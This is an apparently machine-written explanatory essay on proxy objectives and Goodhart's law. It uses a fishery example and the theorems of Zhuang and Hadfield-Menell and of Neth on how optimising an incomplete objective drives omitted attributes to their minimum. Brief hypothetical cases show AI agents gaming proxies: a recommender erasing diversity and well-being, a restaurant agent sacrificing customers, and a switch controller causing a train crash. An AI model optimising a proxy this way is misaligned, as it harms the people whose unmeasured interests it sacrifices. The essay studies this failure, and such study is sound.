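# Proxy objectives that count visible returns and omit the environment behind them

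## What a proxy objective is and what it can leave out

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of what they want. Schools work towards test scores because education is hard to measure, and people similarly use step counts for health, gross domestic product for welfare, and citation counts for good research. The philosopher Sven Neth gives these examples in *Against Proxy Optimization* and grants that proxies are useful, since they let people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure. A particular problem arises when the proxy is a return (a harvest, a year's output, the hours that users spend on a website) that depends on something nobody counts. Whoever is pursuing the return can then raise it by using up the thing it depends on. This problem is old in economics and has become a practical one in machine learning, where engineers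 have to give a system some number to raise.

### A manager and a fishery

The owner of a fishing company might pay its manager a set amount for each tonne of the yearly catch. The owner is the principal, the person or body on whose behalf someone else optimises. The catch is the proxy objective. To optimise it, the manager keeps looking for ways to catch more fish, such as buying boats, sending them out in worse weather, working the grounds where young fish gather, or switching to a finer net.

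The owner presumably wants more than tonnes. She may also want an income in ten years as well as this year, and she may want her crew to come home safely. True utility is how good the outcome is by her own standard, whether or not anyone can measure it. The manager's contract covers only part of it.

Neth describes the relation between a proxy and true utility using a simple model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. A state of the world is a list of *n* numerical features. True utility is a function of all *n* features, while the proxy is a function of only *k* of them, where *k* < *n*. Neth calls this a subset proxy and contrasts it with two other kinds. One covers all the right features but weighs them wrongly, as when someone who does not know the weights in αx + βy just adds x and y. The other, a correlated proxy, measures something nobody values because it usually moves together with something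 people do value. The fish catch is a subset proxy for an owner who sells the fish, and a correlated proxy for a ministry that uses the same figure to judge how the sea is doing.

A feature in this model need not be a dimension of value. Neth mentions this in passing, but it matters a good deal here because some of what a proxy leaves out produces other things, and people may care about it only for that reason.

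### Attributes and dependencies

Suppose the nets drown seabirds and the owner minds. The seabirds are then an omitted attribute, which is something the principal cares about but the proxy does not measure. The catch does not depend on the seabirds, so a fleet that killed every gannet within range could land as many tonnes the year after.

The contract also leaves out the fish still in the sea, although every tonne landed comes from them. They are an omitted dependency, something the proxy does not measure but which produces or helps produce the measured return. An owner who looks only at landings will never learn of harm to the birds, but she will eventually learn of harm to the fish, possibly too late. A manager who cares only about tonnes but expects to hold the job for thirty years has a reason to spare the fish but not the birds.

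The same thing can be both a dependency and an omitted attribute. If the owner would sell the last cod at the right price, the cod stock is only a dependency. If the principal is instead a coastal town that likes having cod in the bay, the stock is also an omitted attribute. Similarly, the birds can be a dependency as well as an omitted attribute. If the crews find shoals by watching where the birds dive, the birds help produce the catch, and the owner may not discover this until they have gone. Which category something belongs to therefore depends partly on what the principal values and partly on facts about production, which she can get wrong.

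### Stocks and flows

A stock is an amount that exists at a moment, such as the fish in the sea on the first of January. A flow is an amount per period, such as the catch over the following year. Next year's stock is this year's stock, plus growth, minus the catch.

Suppose a fishery has 1,000 tonnes of fish and the stock grows by a fifth each year (real populations are less regular). The fleet can catch 200 tonnes a year indefinitely without shrinking the stock. If it catches 300 tonnes a year instead, the stock falls to 900 tonnes after the first year, then to 780, 636, 463, 256 and 7. For six years the manager reports a catch half as large again as a cautious manager would, and is paid accordingly. In the seventh year there is almost nothing left to catch, and by the ninth the cautious fishery has caught up on total landings. The catch record is the same for years one and six, although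 growth supplied two thirds of the catch in year one and only about a sixth in year six.

Return figures are usually flows, mostly for practical reasons. Owners pay wages and taxes by the period and want a figure for the same period. Flows also tend to pass a point where someone can measure them, such as the quay where workers weigh the fish. Someone has to estimate the fish still in the water, which costs money and leaves a margin of error, and the parties to a contract are likely to argue over payments based on an estimate.

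"Stock" and "dependency" mean different things. The bird population is also a stock, and a fishery can depend on a flow, such as the young fish that drift in each spring from another bay.

### Watching a number and steering by it

A measure that is useful for monitoring a system may be a poor means of controlling it. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, less reliably, births a year or so later. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would probably achieve very little, because couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying.

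Similarly, what the catch indicates depends on how it is used. While the owner only reads the figure and the fleet fishes as it always has, a falling catch is a fair sign that fish are getting scarcer. Once the manager's pay depends on the catch, he adds boats and hours, and the figure comes to reflect his effort at least as much as how many fish there are.

The usual name for this is Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England on monetary policy from 1968 to 1985. His memoir, Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, describes its origin. In 1970 the Bank published his finding of a fairly stable relation in Britain between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting the direct controls on lending by the main banks, which the government had kept almost continuously since 1939. It reasoned that if the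 relation was stable, interest rates would be enough to keep money in check. The new policy began in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the relation collapsed within a couple of years of Goodhart's estimating it.

Goodhart's own explanation is that the change of regime set the banks competing for deposits, with interest so attractive that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing from a bank and depositing the loan again. The old relation had depended on the old controls. His critics blamed lax monetary policy instead. What intrigued him was that the relation for narrow money, which the Bank had not picked as its main gauge, held up, and that in most developed countries the definition that failed worst was almost always the one the central bank preferred. (Money is a stock,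 incidentally, so a proxy does not have to be a flow.)

Goodhart turned this into a remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He later described the remark as a jocular footnote. The evidence for it was some monetary series from a few disturbed years, which is weak support for a law.

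The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, traces it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote it in 1997 about examinations. Her article, *'Improving ratings'*, is about the auditing of British universities, not central banks. Goodhart described a relation between variables that an authority tries to exploit, whereas Strathern described what happens to a single measure when people have to meet it. Goodhart's wording also includes "tend to", which the popular version lacks, although he left it out himself when he recalled the law in 1997.

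Neither wording implies that anything gets worse except the statistic. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising a metric is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. The fishery is a case of the strong law, because the owner loses fish even though the catch is still measured accurately.

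The American psychologist Donald Campbell came closer to this in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976; a version was presented in 1974). He claimed that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the more its use will distort the processes it should monitor. Campbell thought his evidence "predominantly anecdotal", but one telling example comes from Soviet factories, where total weight and number of items were both useful summaries of output until planners made them official goals. Nail factories then made their largest nails if the goal was in tonnes and their smallest if it was in items.

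### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which the relation between a measure and a goal can fail under pressure, and they think these often occur together. In their basic set-up, a regulator has a goal *G* but can act only on a metric *M*, and accepts states of the world where *M* reaches some threshold.

In the regressional case, *M* is *G* plus noise, so selecting for high *M* also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player. If goal and noise are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, candidates who score 4 have an average true value of 2. They fall short of their score but are still better, on average, than a random pick. However, El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends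 on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, and that long tails, which make enormous discrepancies less rare, favour the harmful version of the law.

Extremal failure occurs when a relation that held under ordinary conditions does not hold at the extremes. For example, wind speed varies with height differently in the lowest layer of the atmosphere than above it, so even a rule learned correctly near the ground will be misleading higher up.

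In the causal mechanism, by contrast, the regulator's own action changes the relation. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine someone who uses a model of wind speeds to build windmills. Enough windmills in one area will alter the wind there, so the model no longer applies. They point out that this can happen even to a regulator who has no uncertainty and understood the original relation perfectly.

Adversarial failure requires a second party with aims of its own. The standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legend, is that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. (This is close to specification gaming, where someone satisfies the letter of an objective without producing the result it stood for.)

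All four mechanisms can operate when a proxy omits part of the system, but not all of them deplete what was omitted. An omitted factor that varies on its own acts as noise. An owner who promotes whichever of ten managers landed the most fish is partly selecting for lucky fishing grounds, which does no harm to fish or birds. Extremal failure fits omissions that hardly mattered on a small scale. Three boats drown so few birds that leaving them out of the contract makes almost no difference, but with sixty boats the omission matters. The adversarial mechanism also applies, since the manager is a second party and his pay is an incentive. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the cobra effect, the agent finds a cause of the metric that the regulator had not observed, or had assumed was constant, and manipulates it. Here, that cause could be hours at sea.

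The causal mechanism most closely matches an omitted dependency. Fishing removes fish, so next year the same boats working the same hours will bring in less. A manager who sincerely believed that the catch was all the owner wanted this year would empty the sea just as fast as a cynical one. The nets also kill seabirds, but losing the birds doesn't affect the catch. How far their numbers fall depends on what the manager saves by not sparing them. In the model that Neth discusses, where every good feature of the world uses up some of a limited budget, they fall to the lowest level possible.

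## What optimisation does to the attributes a proxy omits

The model in which the seabirds fall to their lowest possible level comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a paper accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020. The paper examines when it becomes counterproductive to have a machine optimise an incomplete objective. It was written about AI systems, but the mathematics applies equally well to a fleet manager or a university department.

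### The model

Here, *L* features describe each state, one for each attribute the principal cares about. She always prefers more of an attribute to less, so true utility *U* rises whenever any attribute rises. Each attribute also has a lower bound, such as zero seabirds.

Resources are limited, so a state *s* is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is a function that also rises with every attribute. *C* can be thought of as the resources a state uses minus the resources available. Once all the available resources are in use, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Both functions are continuous, so very small changes in the attributes have very small effects on their values.

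The principal has to work through an agent, whose proxy counts only *J* of the *L* attributes and rises with each one it counts. The agent moves the world gradually away from its starting state without exceeding the budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about the path except that the proxy eventually approaches its highest possible value, so their results hold for any optimisation method that eventually succeeds. They also consider an agent that holds the omitted attributes fixed and a principal who revises the proxy along the way, but the theorems below apply to a fixed proxy and an agent that is free to change the omitted attributes.

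### Why omitted attributes end at their minimum

Theorem 1 in the paper is that if the agent's path settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. To prove this, suppose one omitted attribute, say the number of seabirds, were still above its minimum at that state. The agent could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, which does not depend on birds. This would free some resources, because every attribute requires some, and the agent could use them to slightly increase an attribute that the proxy counts. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy value, so the agent would not have reached the highest value.

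On a fishing boat, the crew might spend an hour a day rigging lines to scare birds away from the nets. As long as they spend any time on this, the manager can raise the catch by moving that time to fishing. Any increase in the catch improves the proxy score, even if one more kilo of fish means losing the last thousand birds.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made the point informally before. As Neth quotes him, a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Under strong assumptions, the theorem shows that the system always sets these variables to their lowest values. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one referee pointed out that the result depends heavily on the assumptions of strict increase and that a hurried reader could miss this.

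The proof that optimisation drives omitted attributes to their minimum relies on certain conditions. If maintaining an omitted attribute takes no resources, lowering it frees none, so the agent has no reason to lower it. If the attribute helps to produce something the proxy counts, lowering it may leave the agent with less to gain. The proof therefore does not cover the fish still in the sea, which produce later catches. The agent also needs enough control over the world to lower the attributes that far. Neth mentions that changes from other causes might keep them away from their minimum, though he thinks it unwise to count on this.

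Neth points out that the theorem also covers correlated proxies, where the principal values only *x* and uses *y* as an indicator of it. This is because the proof requires the proxy to rise with the attributes it counts, but doesn't require true utility to rise with them. Suppose *x* and *y* both cost money. Ordinarily a larger budget means more of both, so they rise and fall together. An agent that maximises *y* moves as much money as it can from *x* to *y*, and the correlation disappears. Neth offers this as an explanation of why correlations fail under optimisation, which Goodhart's law describes but doesn't explain.

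### A recommendation system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a website that ranks content for its users. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of these four attributes. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a constraint that represents the users' limited attention and the space on the page. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

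In the model, raising any attribute must use more resources. The constraint breaks this rule for negative values because it squares each attribute, so lowering diversity from 0 to −1 would use resources instead of freeing them. Setting a lower bound of 0 on all four attributes avoids this. In this example, the site also starts with a simple chronological ranking, under which diversity and well-being are high, and the proxy is the sum of the two attributes it counts.

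| State | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Highest true utility | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| True utility back at its starting level | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

As the proxy rises from 4 to 10, true utility rises from 16 to 20, the maximum for any feasible state. Raising the proxy further lowers true utility. This is called overoptimisation.

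The reason is that each further gain in revenue requires a larger loss of diversity. When all four attributes are at 5, a small gain in revenue requires an equally small loss of diversity. When revenue is at 7 and diversity at 1, the same gain requires a loss seven times as large. The designers would refuse that trade, but it still raises the proxy score.

Much of the harm therefore comes late in the optimisation. An agent that stopped at 99% of the highest possible proxy value would leave the designers as well off as they were at the start, with a true utility of 16. Gaining the last 1% lowers true utility to about 14.1.

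Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that true utility eventually falls whichever two attributes the designers choose. In the version with these numbers, it ends at 14.1 for every pair, because the four attributes enter the sums in the same way. With a proxy that counts only one attribute, it ends at 10. With a proxy that counts three, it ends at about 17.3, which is below the best possible outcome but above the start, so an incomplete proxy can be better than no optimisation even in an example built to show the danger.

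### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 1 describes where the omitted attributes end up, but it does not imply that the principal is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the end state "may not even be suboptimal". Their Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large.

They call optimisation *u*-costly if true utility is bound to end at or below the number *u* when the proxy converges to its highest possible value. (If the proxy only keeps coming back towards that value, true utility need only keep coming back to about *u* or lower.) Theorem 2 then states that two things are equivalent:

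- For every number *u*, the set of states that satisfy *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and have true utility of at least *u* is compact.
- For every number *u*, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy based on fewer than *L* attributes, and every omitted attribute *k*, there is a number *B* such that optimisation is *u*-costly if the lower bound of *k* is below *B*.

Such a set is compact if it includes its boundary and has finite extent in every direction. This test does not use the lower bounds. In effect, compactness means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually exceed the budget or push true utility below *u*. For example, no amount of revenue could make up for an endless fall in well-being.

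The equivalent statement is more alarming. For any level of true utility, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy will bring the principal down to that level if any one of the omitted attributes can fall far enough. Neth writes that "some unmentioned feature" has this property, whereas in the original every omitted attribute has it. The principal would therefore need to limit how far each omitted attribute can fall, while on Neth's version she might hope to escape by limiting only the dangerous one.

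The proof that compactness leads to this result builds on the proof of Theorem 1. The feasible states with true utility of at least *u* form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy value in the set. Lowering the omitted attribute *k* slightly from that state makes room to increase an attribute the proxy counts. If *k* can go that low, the new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value than any state in the set. An agent that maximises the proxy must therefore end in a state with true utility below *u*. For the converse, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suppose that the set is not compact for some *u* and construct a proxy and a path along which the proxy rises as far as it can while true utility keeps returning to *u* or above.

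It is hard to judge directly whether real preferences and constraints meet the compactness condition, so the paper also gives simpler conditions that guarantee it. Both *U* and *C* must be sums of separate terms, one for each attribute. The marginal cost of every attribute must stay above some fixed positive number. Each attribute's sensitivity, which is the extra utility from a little more of it divided by the extra cost, must never rise as the attribute grows and must tend to zero.

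Flo gives a plainer summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI alignment research. Under the summary's assumptions, each attribute has diminishing returns, the resources it requires and the value it adds do not depend on the levels of the others, and improving it always takes at least a certain amount of resources. If the attributes' minimum levels are also low enough, the principal would have done better not to use the system.

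Diminishing returns are fairly common, but requiring a separate term for each attribute is much more restrictive. It rules out a community for which diverse content matters more when people are getting on badly. The referee who worried about strict increase called this requirement "an incredibly strong assumption". But it is only part of a sufficient condition, so preferences that violate it can still meet the compactness condition.

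The recommendation example does not illustrate limitless loss, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe it as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2. Because the constraint is a sum of squares, improving an attribute near zero uses almost no resources, and pushing it further below zero uses more. The agent would therefore stop at zero even if well-being could go far lower, and true utility would still end at 14.1. It could end lower only if the constraint kept freeing resources as well-being fell.

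### Whether it is bad to minimise what the proxy omits

Neth puts the general case against proxies as a short argument:

1. Maximising the proxy drives all omitted attributes to their minimum.
2. It is bad if all omitted attributes are at their minimum.
3. So maximising the proxy is bad.

The opening premise comes from Theorem 1. The claim that the minimum is bad needs a separate defence, because it is sometimes false. In one of Neth's examples, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, the proxy is *y*, and the constraint is *x* + *y* ≤ 5. A unit of *y* uses as much of the constraint as a unit of *x* and adds twice as much utility. The best choice is therefore to put everything into *y*, as an agent that ignores *x* does.

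Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's compactness condition excludes this case, since one could lower *x* and raise *y* forever without losing utility. Neth still rejects the condition as a general account of when proxies do harm, and his objections are easiest to see in a second example. The principal cares about two attributes, *x* and *y*, which might be happiness and beauty. True utility is *x* + *y*, neither attribute can be negative, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is highest, at about 6.64, when both attributes are about 3.32. The proxy counts only *x*, and maximising it gives *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0, so true utility is only about 4.25.

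If the world starts at (3, 3), true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. Again, most of the proxy gain is harmless, since the state (4, 2) is feasible and keeps true utility at 6. If the world starts at (2, 2), true utility rises from 4 to 4.25, so the principal is slightly better off than if she had done nothing.

The compactness condition does not depend on where the world starts, so it holds from both starting points. From (2, 2), the proxy does no harm only because *y* cannot fall below zero. If *y* could fall to −1, true utility would end at about 3.3. The condition therefore shows only that a proxy would do harm if the attributes it omits could fall far enough, which may not be possible.

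It is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value. If utility never falls below 0, for instance, the states with a utility of at least −1 are all those that satisfy the cost constraint. That set is unbounded, because one can always lower an attribute further and stay within the budget. Neth shows how odd the exclusion is by replacing *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + *e*⁻⁽ˣ⁺ʸ⁾), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks the states in the same order, and the proxy still pushes the world into the same corner, so it seems strange to say that the proxy fails under one function and not the other.

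I think the objection is right about harm in general, but it is a little unfair to Theorem 2.

Theorem 2 is about unbounded loss, which is impossible if the utility function has a lowest value. Neth asks instead when a proxy leaves the principal worse off than she could be, or than she already is.

Neth proposes two conditions of his own. One, Minimal Balance, is that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. By Theorem 1, maximising the proxy puts all the omitted attributes at their minimum, so if the condition holds, it cannot lead to a best state. In the example, the best state has *y* at 3.32, so Minimal Balance holds from either starting point. Neth defends the condition by comparing the attributes to people bargaining over a fixed sum, where a good settlement would be unlikely to give nothing to everyone absent from the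 talks.

But missing the best outcome may not matter much if the proxy still improves on the present. Actual Balance, a stricter condition, requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. It holds at (3, 3), where the present is worth 6 and no state with *y* = 0 is worth more than 4.25. It fails at (2, 2), where the present is worth only 4. Accordingly, optimising the proxy makes things worse from (3, 3) but better from (2, 2).

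Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. In the recommendation example, the designers could set diversity to zero, raise the other three attributes to about 5.77 and reach a total of 17.3, which is better than their starting 16. The same is true of well-being, so Actual Balance fails, but optimising the proxy still lowers the total to 14.1. This is possible because the condition covers each omitted attribute separately, while optimising the proxy minimises all of them together. A weaker condition, that every feasible state with all the omitted attributes at their minimum is worse than the present, would be enough for Neth's conclusion and holds here.

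Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove. If losing some attribute entirely would be worse than the present, whatever came in return, the conclusion follows from Theorem 1 in one step. Still, the principal can try to judge whether the condition holds. The owner of the fishing company can ask whether any catch her fleet could land would make up for having no seabirds at all. Neth expects the answer to be no because the world is already somewhat balanced, often for good reasons. That argument is more convincing for an owner who starts with healthy bird colonies and a decent income than for one whose business is failing.

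Both conditions have the advantage of requiring less precise preferences. Another NeurIPS referee doubted that a fixed list of numbers leading to a single value could capture what people want. For Actual Balance, the principal only has to say which states are better than others, and Neth allows that the principal may be unable to compare some of them. For Minimal Balance, the principal only has to know which states are best.

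Measuring the loss from optimising a proxy, however, requires that differences in utility be meaningful. Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility at the proxy's maximum, which is about 2.4 in his example. Actual proxy loss is the present true utility minus the true utility at the proxy's maximum, which is about 1.75 from (3, 3) and about −0.25 from (2, 2). The ideal loss indicates the value of better measurement. The principal should find out and maximise the true utility function if doing so would use up less than 2.4 units of utility. These definitions assume that a single state maximises the proxy. If several do, one could use the one with the lowest true utility.

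All of this describes where optimisation ends. Theorem 1 doesn't cover how long it takes to get there, and the agent may never get close. True utility also doesn't have to rise before it falls. If the website had started with all four attributes at 5, any gain in the proxy would have lowered true utility immediately.

### Whether naming every attribute is enough

An obvious response is to include every attribute in the proxy. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines "tradeoff proxies", which rise with every attribute the principal cares about but may trade them off at the wrong rates. For instance, if true utility is 2*a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b* is a tradeoff proxy.

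The Pareto frontier consists of the states where no attribute can rise without another falling. They call a proxy η-catastrophic if the expected true utility ends at or below the number η as optimisation becomes ever more powerful, whatever the starting probabilities and the method of optimisation. Suppose the set of feasible attribute levels is bounded, and both true utility and the proxy are continuous and strictly increasing. Then an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some state on the frontier has a true utility of η or less.

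Maximising a proxy that rises with every attribute always leads to the frontier, since anywhere else the agent could improve one attribute without worsening another. It is harder to show the converse, that every point on the frontier is the optimum of some such proxy. For each point, Cross and colleagues construct an increasing function whose only maximum is at that point.

One example is an AI agent that runs a restaurant and has accurate figures for the number of meals served and for customer satisfaction. Its objective rises with both, but the agent could still buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely, because that point is also on the frontier.

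On the recommendation site, the worst points on the frontier have one attribute at 10 and the rest at 0. True utility there is 10, lower than the 14.1 from omitting two attributes. So a proxy that includes every attribute can do worse than one that omits some, if its weights are bad enough.

Suppose the proxy is a weighted sum of all four attributes, with revenue and engagement quality given twice the weight of diversity and well-being. True utility then ends at about 19.0, just below the best possible 20. With ten times the weight, it ends at about 15.5, slightly below the starting 16. Omitting an attribute is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. In this example, including every attribute with roughly the right weights therefore helps a great deal, even though some weights would still be catastrophic.

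Cross and colleagues make the same reservation about their own results, which show that catastrophic proxies exist but not that anyone is likely to end up with one. Estimating that likelihood would require knowing how probable the various proxies are. They also find that the worst outcome is possible only if the feasible set contains an unusual kind of point, one that is better in at least one respect and worse in at least one other than every other point in the set. They call this "not terribly natural". The worst outcome cannot happen on the recommendation site, because the worst state has all four attributes at 0 and is not on the frontier.

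The same paper considers proxies that agree with true utility almost everywhere. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which makes four possible settings. The proxy gives the right value to three of them but the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash, so the agent chooses the crash. More generally, if there are finitely many states and none of them is perfect, a single wrong value is enough to make a proxy catastrophic. In a continuous world, one can always build such a proxy by adding a very thin spike at the worst state. Cross and colleagues admit that the spike is artificial and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. But the example shows why a high rate of agreement is poor reassurance, since an optimiser picks the state with the highest proxy value, even if that value is wrong.

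Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, instead ask how many bits of information about the true objective a designer would have to put into a proxy to make it safe. They study fixed objectives that score outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent brings about a catastrophe with virtually any such objective, and a safe one would require a prohibitively large amount of information. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions. In their example, a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software may cause minor problems if it acts at random, but it would need considerable competence to do serious damage.

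Their conclusion depends on how complicated the true objective is. For the recommendation site, four roughly correct weights would be enough. Marklund and colleagues argue that in a complex environment, nothing nearly that short would be enough, and neither would a reward function that a neural network learned from a large set of human choices.

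## When the omitted thing produces the measured return

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, attributes compete for resources but none produces another, so the model fits the case of the seabirds much better than that of the fish. (This is inferred from the form of their constraint, not taken from their paper.) A model of an omitted dependency needs to include time, because the fish that remain this year determine how many there can be next year.

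### A fishery with logistic growth

In the earlier example, the stock grew by a fifth each year however many fish there were. Growth normally slows as the water fills up, and the usual way to represent this is the logistic equation. The American biologist Schaefer (1954), in *Some Aspects of the Dynamics of Populations Important to the Management of the Commercial Marine Fisheries*, worked out what such growth implies for the catch a fleet can sustain. Suppose a fishery has *S* tonnes of fish at the start of the year and

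growth = 0.4 × *S* × (1 − *S*/1000)

The water can support 1,000 tonnes of fish, and the stock stops growing when it reaches that size. When fish are very scarce, the stock grows by almost 40% a year, but this adds few tonnes. Growth is greatest at 500 tonnes, when the stock adds 100 tonnes a year. A fleet that takes 100 tonnes from a stock of 500 will therefore find 500 again the next year. This largest repeatable catch is the maximum sustainable yield.

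Now suppose the stock is at 500 tonnes and the manager takes 150 a year instead. Rounded to the nearest tonne, the result is:

| Year | Stock at start | Growth | Catch | Stock at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 150 | 450 |
| 2 | 450 | 99 | 150 | 399 |
| 3 | 399 | 96 | 150 | 345 |
| 4 | 345 | 90 | 150 | 285 |
| 5 | 285 | 82 | 150 | 217 |
| 6 | 217 | 68 | 150 | 135 |
| 7 | 135 | 47 | 150 | 31 |
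| 8 | 31 | 12 | 44 | 0 |

The catch holds at 150 tonnes a year for seven years. In the eighth year the manager can land at most 44 tonnes, and only by taking every fish. His total is then 1,094 tonnes. A fleet taking 100 tonnes a year passes that total in year 11.

The decline speeds up because a smaller stock grows by less while the catch stays the same. After a single year at 150 tonnes, the remaining 450 tonnes grow by only 99, so the stock would keep shrinking even if the fleet went back to catching 100 a year. It would lose one tonne in the first year and more each year after that, and the fish would run out in a little under fifty years. For the stock to recover, the fleet has to catch less than it used to for a while.

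### The value of a fish left in the sea

The catch figure credits the manager with 50 extra tonnes a year and charges him nothing for the fish that are no longer there. The owner could charge him by adding a term:

net return = catch + λ × change in stock

Here λ (lambda) is the shadow price, the future value that the owner loses when the stock shrinks by one unit now. If she values a tonne in the sea the same as a tonne on the quay, λ is 1. The net figures for the seven years are then 100, 99, 96, 90, 82, 68 and 47. They fall from the second year, while the catch stays at 150.

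These are the numbers in the growth column of the table. The change in stock is growth minus catch, so the formula is equivalent to

net return = (1 − λ) × catch + λ × growth

When λ is 1, landing another tonne adds exactly as much to the manager's result as losing it from the sea subtracts, so his result depends only on how well the stock is growing. When λ is below 1, he can improve this year's figure by catching more. This is the case with a bonus on catch alone, which sets λ to 0. When λ is above 1, he can improve the figure by catching less.

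Even with such a bonus, a manager who expects to stay for decades has his own reason to spare some fish. That reason can weaken or disappear if he is leaving soon, if he cares much less about later bonuses than present ones, or if other people may catch whatever he spares.

### Short horizons

Suppose a manager gives equal weight to every tonne he lands but will leave after ten years. His total catch is the 500 tonnes he starts with, plus ten years of growth, minus whatever he leaves behind. To maximize it, he keeps the stock at 500 tonnes, where growth is greatest, until the tenth year, when he catches everything. He therefore lands 100 tonnes a year for nine years and 600 in the tenth. During the first nine years, an owner would have no reason to complain about the catch or the stock.

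If his boats can land only 150 tonnes a year, he has to start depleting the stock about seven years before he leaves. On a seven-year contract he starts immediately, and the table above shows his best plan. He lands 1,050 tonnes instead of 700 and leaves his successor a stock of 31 tonnes.

The fish themselves still don't fit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but their theorem covers this case if each year's catch counts as a separate attribute. A larger catch in one year leaves fewer fish for every later year, so the yearly catches compete with one another as the model requires. A ten-year contract omits the catch in year eleven and every later year. Under the theorem, omitted attributes fall to their minimum, which here is zero, and the manager does leave his successor no fish to catch if his boats can land everything in the last year.

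### High discount rates

An owner with no plans to leave may also deplete the stock if she would much rather have fish now than later. Her discount rate, δ, measures how strong that preference is. At 10% a year, she values 110 tonnes next year as much as 100 tonnes this year, perhaps because she could sell the fish now and earn 10% on the money.

In two articles published in 1973, the mathematician Colin Clark showed that a rational owner with complete control of a fishery might fish it close to extinction. If catching fish costs nothing, the stock that is best for her in this example is

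best stock = 500 × (1 − δ/0.4)

The formula treats a fish in the sea as an investment. At a stock of 375 tonnes, one more tonne in the sea adds 0.1 tonnes to growth every year. An owner with a discount rate of 10% can earn the same by landing it, so 375 is her best stock. She would fish a larger stock down to that level, because its last tonne adds less, and let a smaller one grow, because its last tonne adds more. Starting from 500 tonnes, she would take 225 in the first year and about 94 a year from then on. Compared with keeping the stock at 500, she lands 125 tonnes more in the first year and about six tonnes less every year after.

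Once δ reaches 0.4, the best stock is zero. The fish population grows by at most 40% a year, even when fish are scarcest, so the money from selling the last of them would grow at least as fast as the population would. Clark applied similar reasoning to blue whales, which breed slowly.

*Fishery Economics* (Morey, 1980) gives the general rule that the owner should keep fishing until her gain from the last fish equals the present value of what she loses in later years by catching it. With a 10% discount rate and the stock at its best level of 375 tonnes, that loss, called the shadow price, is exactly one tonne per tonne caught, so λ = 1 is right. With only 31 tonnes left, it would be nearly four, provided she then stopped fishing until the stock recovered, because each surviving fish would contribute to several years of rapid growth. A constant λ of 1 therefore penalizes the manager too little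 in the later years, when he does the most damage.

Following Morey's rule can also lead to very low catches. If the stock has fallen to 135 tonnes, the owner should land nothing for three years and only about 25 tonnes in the fourth, while the net figure with λ = 1 would rise from 47 to 86.

Clark's formula assumes that fish cost nothing to catch. Usually they cost more as they get scarcer, because the boats have to search for longer. Suppose a tonne sells for 1 and costs 200/*S* to catch, so that the cost doubles when the stock halves. If *p* is the price and *c* the cost of catching a tonne, Morey's rule puts the best stock at the level where δ × (*p* − *c*) equals the rate at which (*p* − *c*) × growth rises with *S*. Treating fishing and growth as continuous, this gives:

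| Discount rate | Best stock if fishing is free | Best stock if a tonne costs 200/*S* to catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 600 |
| 10% | 375 | 523 |
| 20% | 250 | 459 |
| 40% | 0 | 370 |
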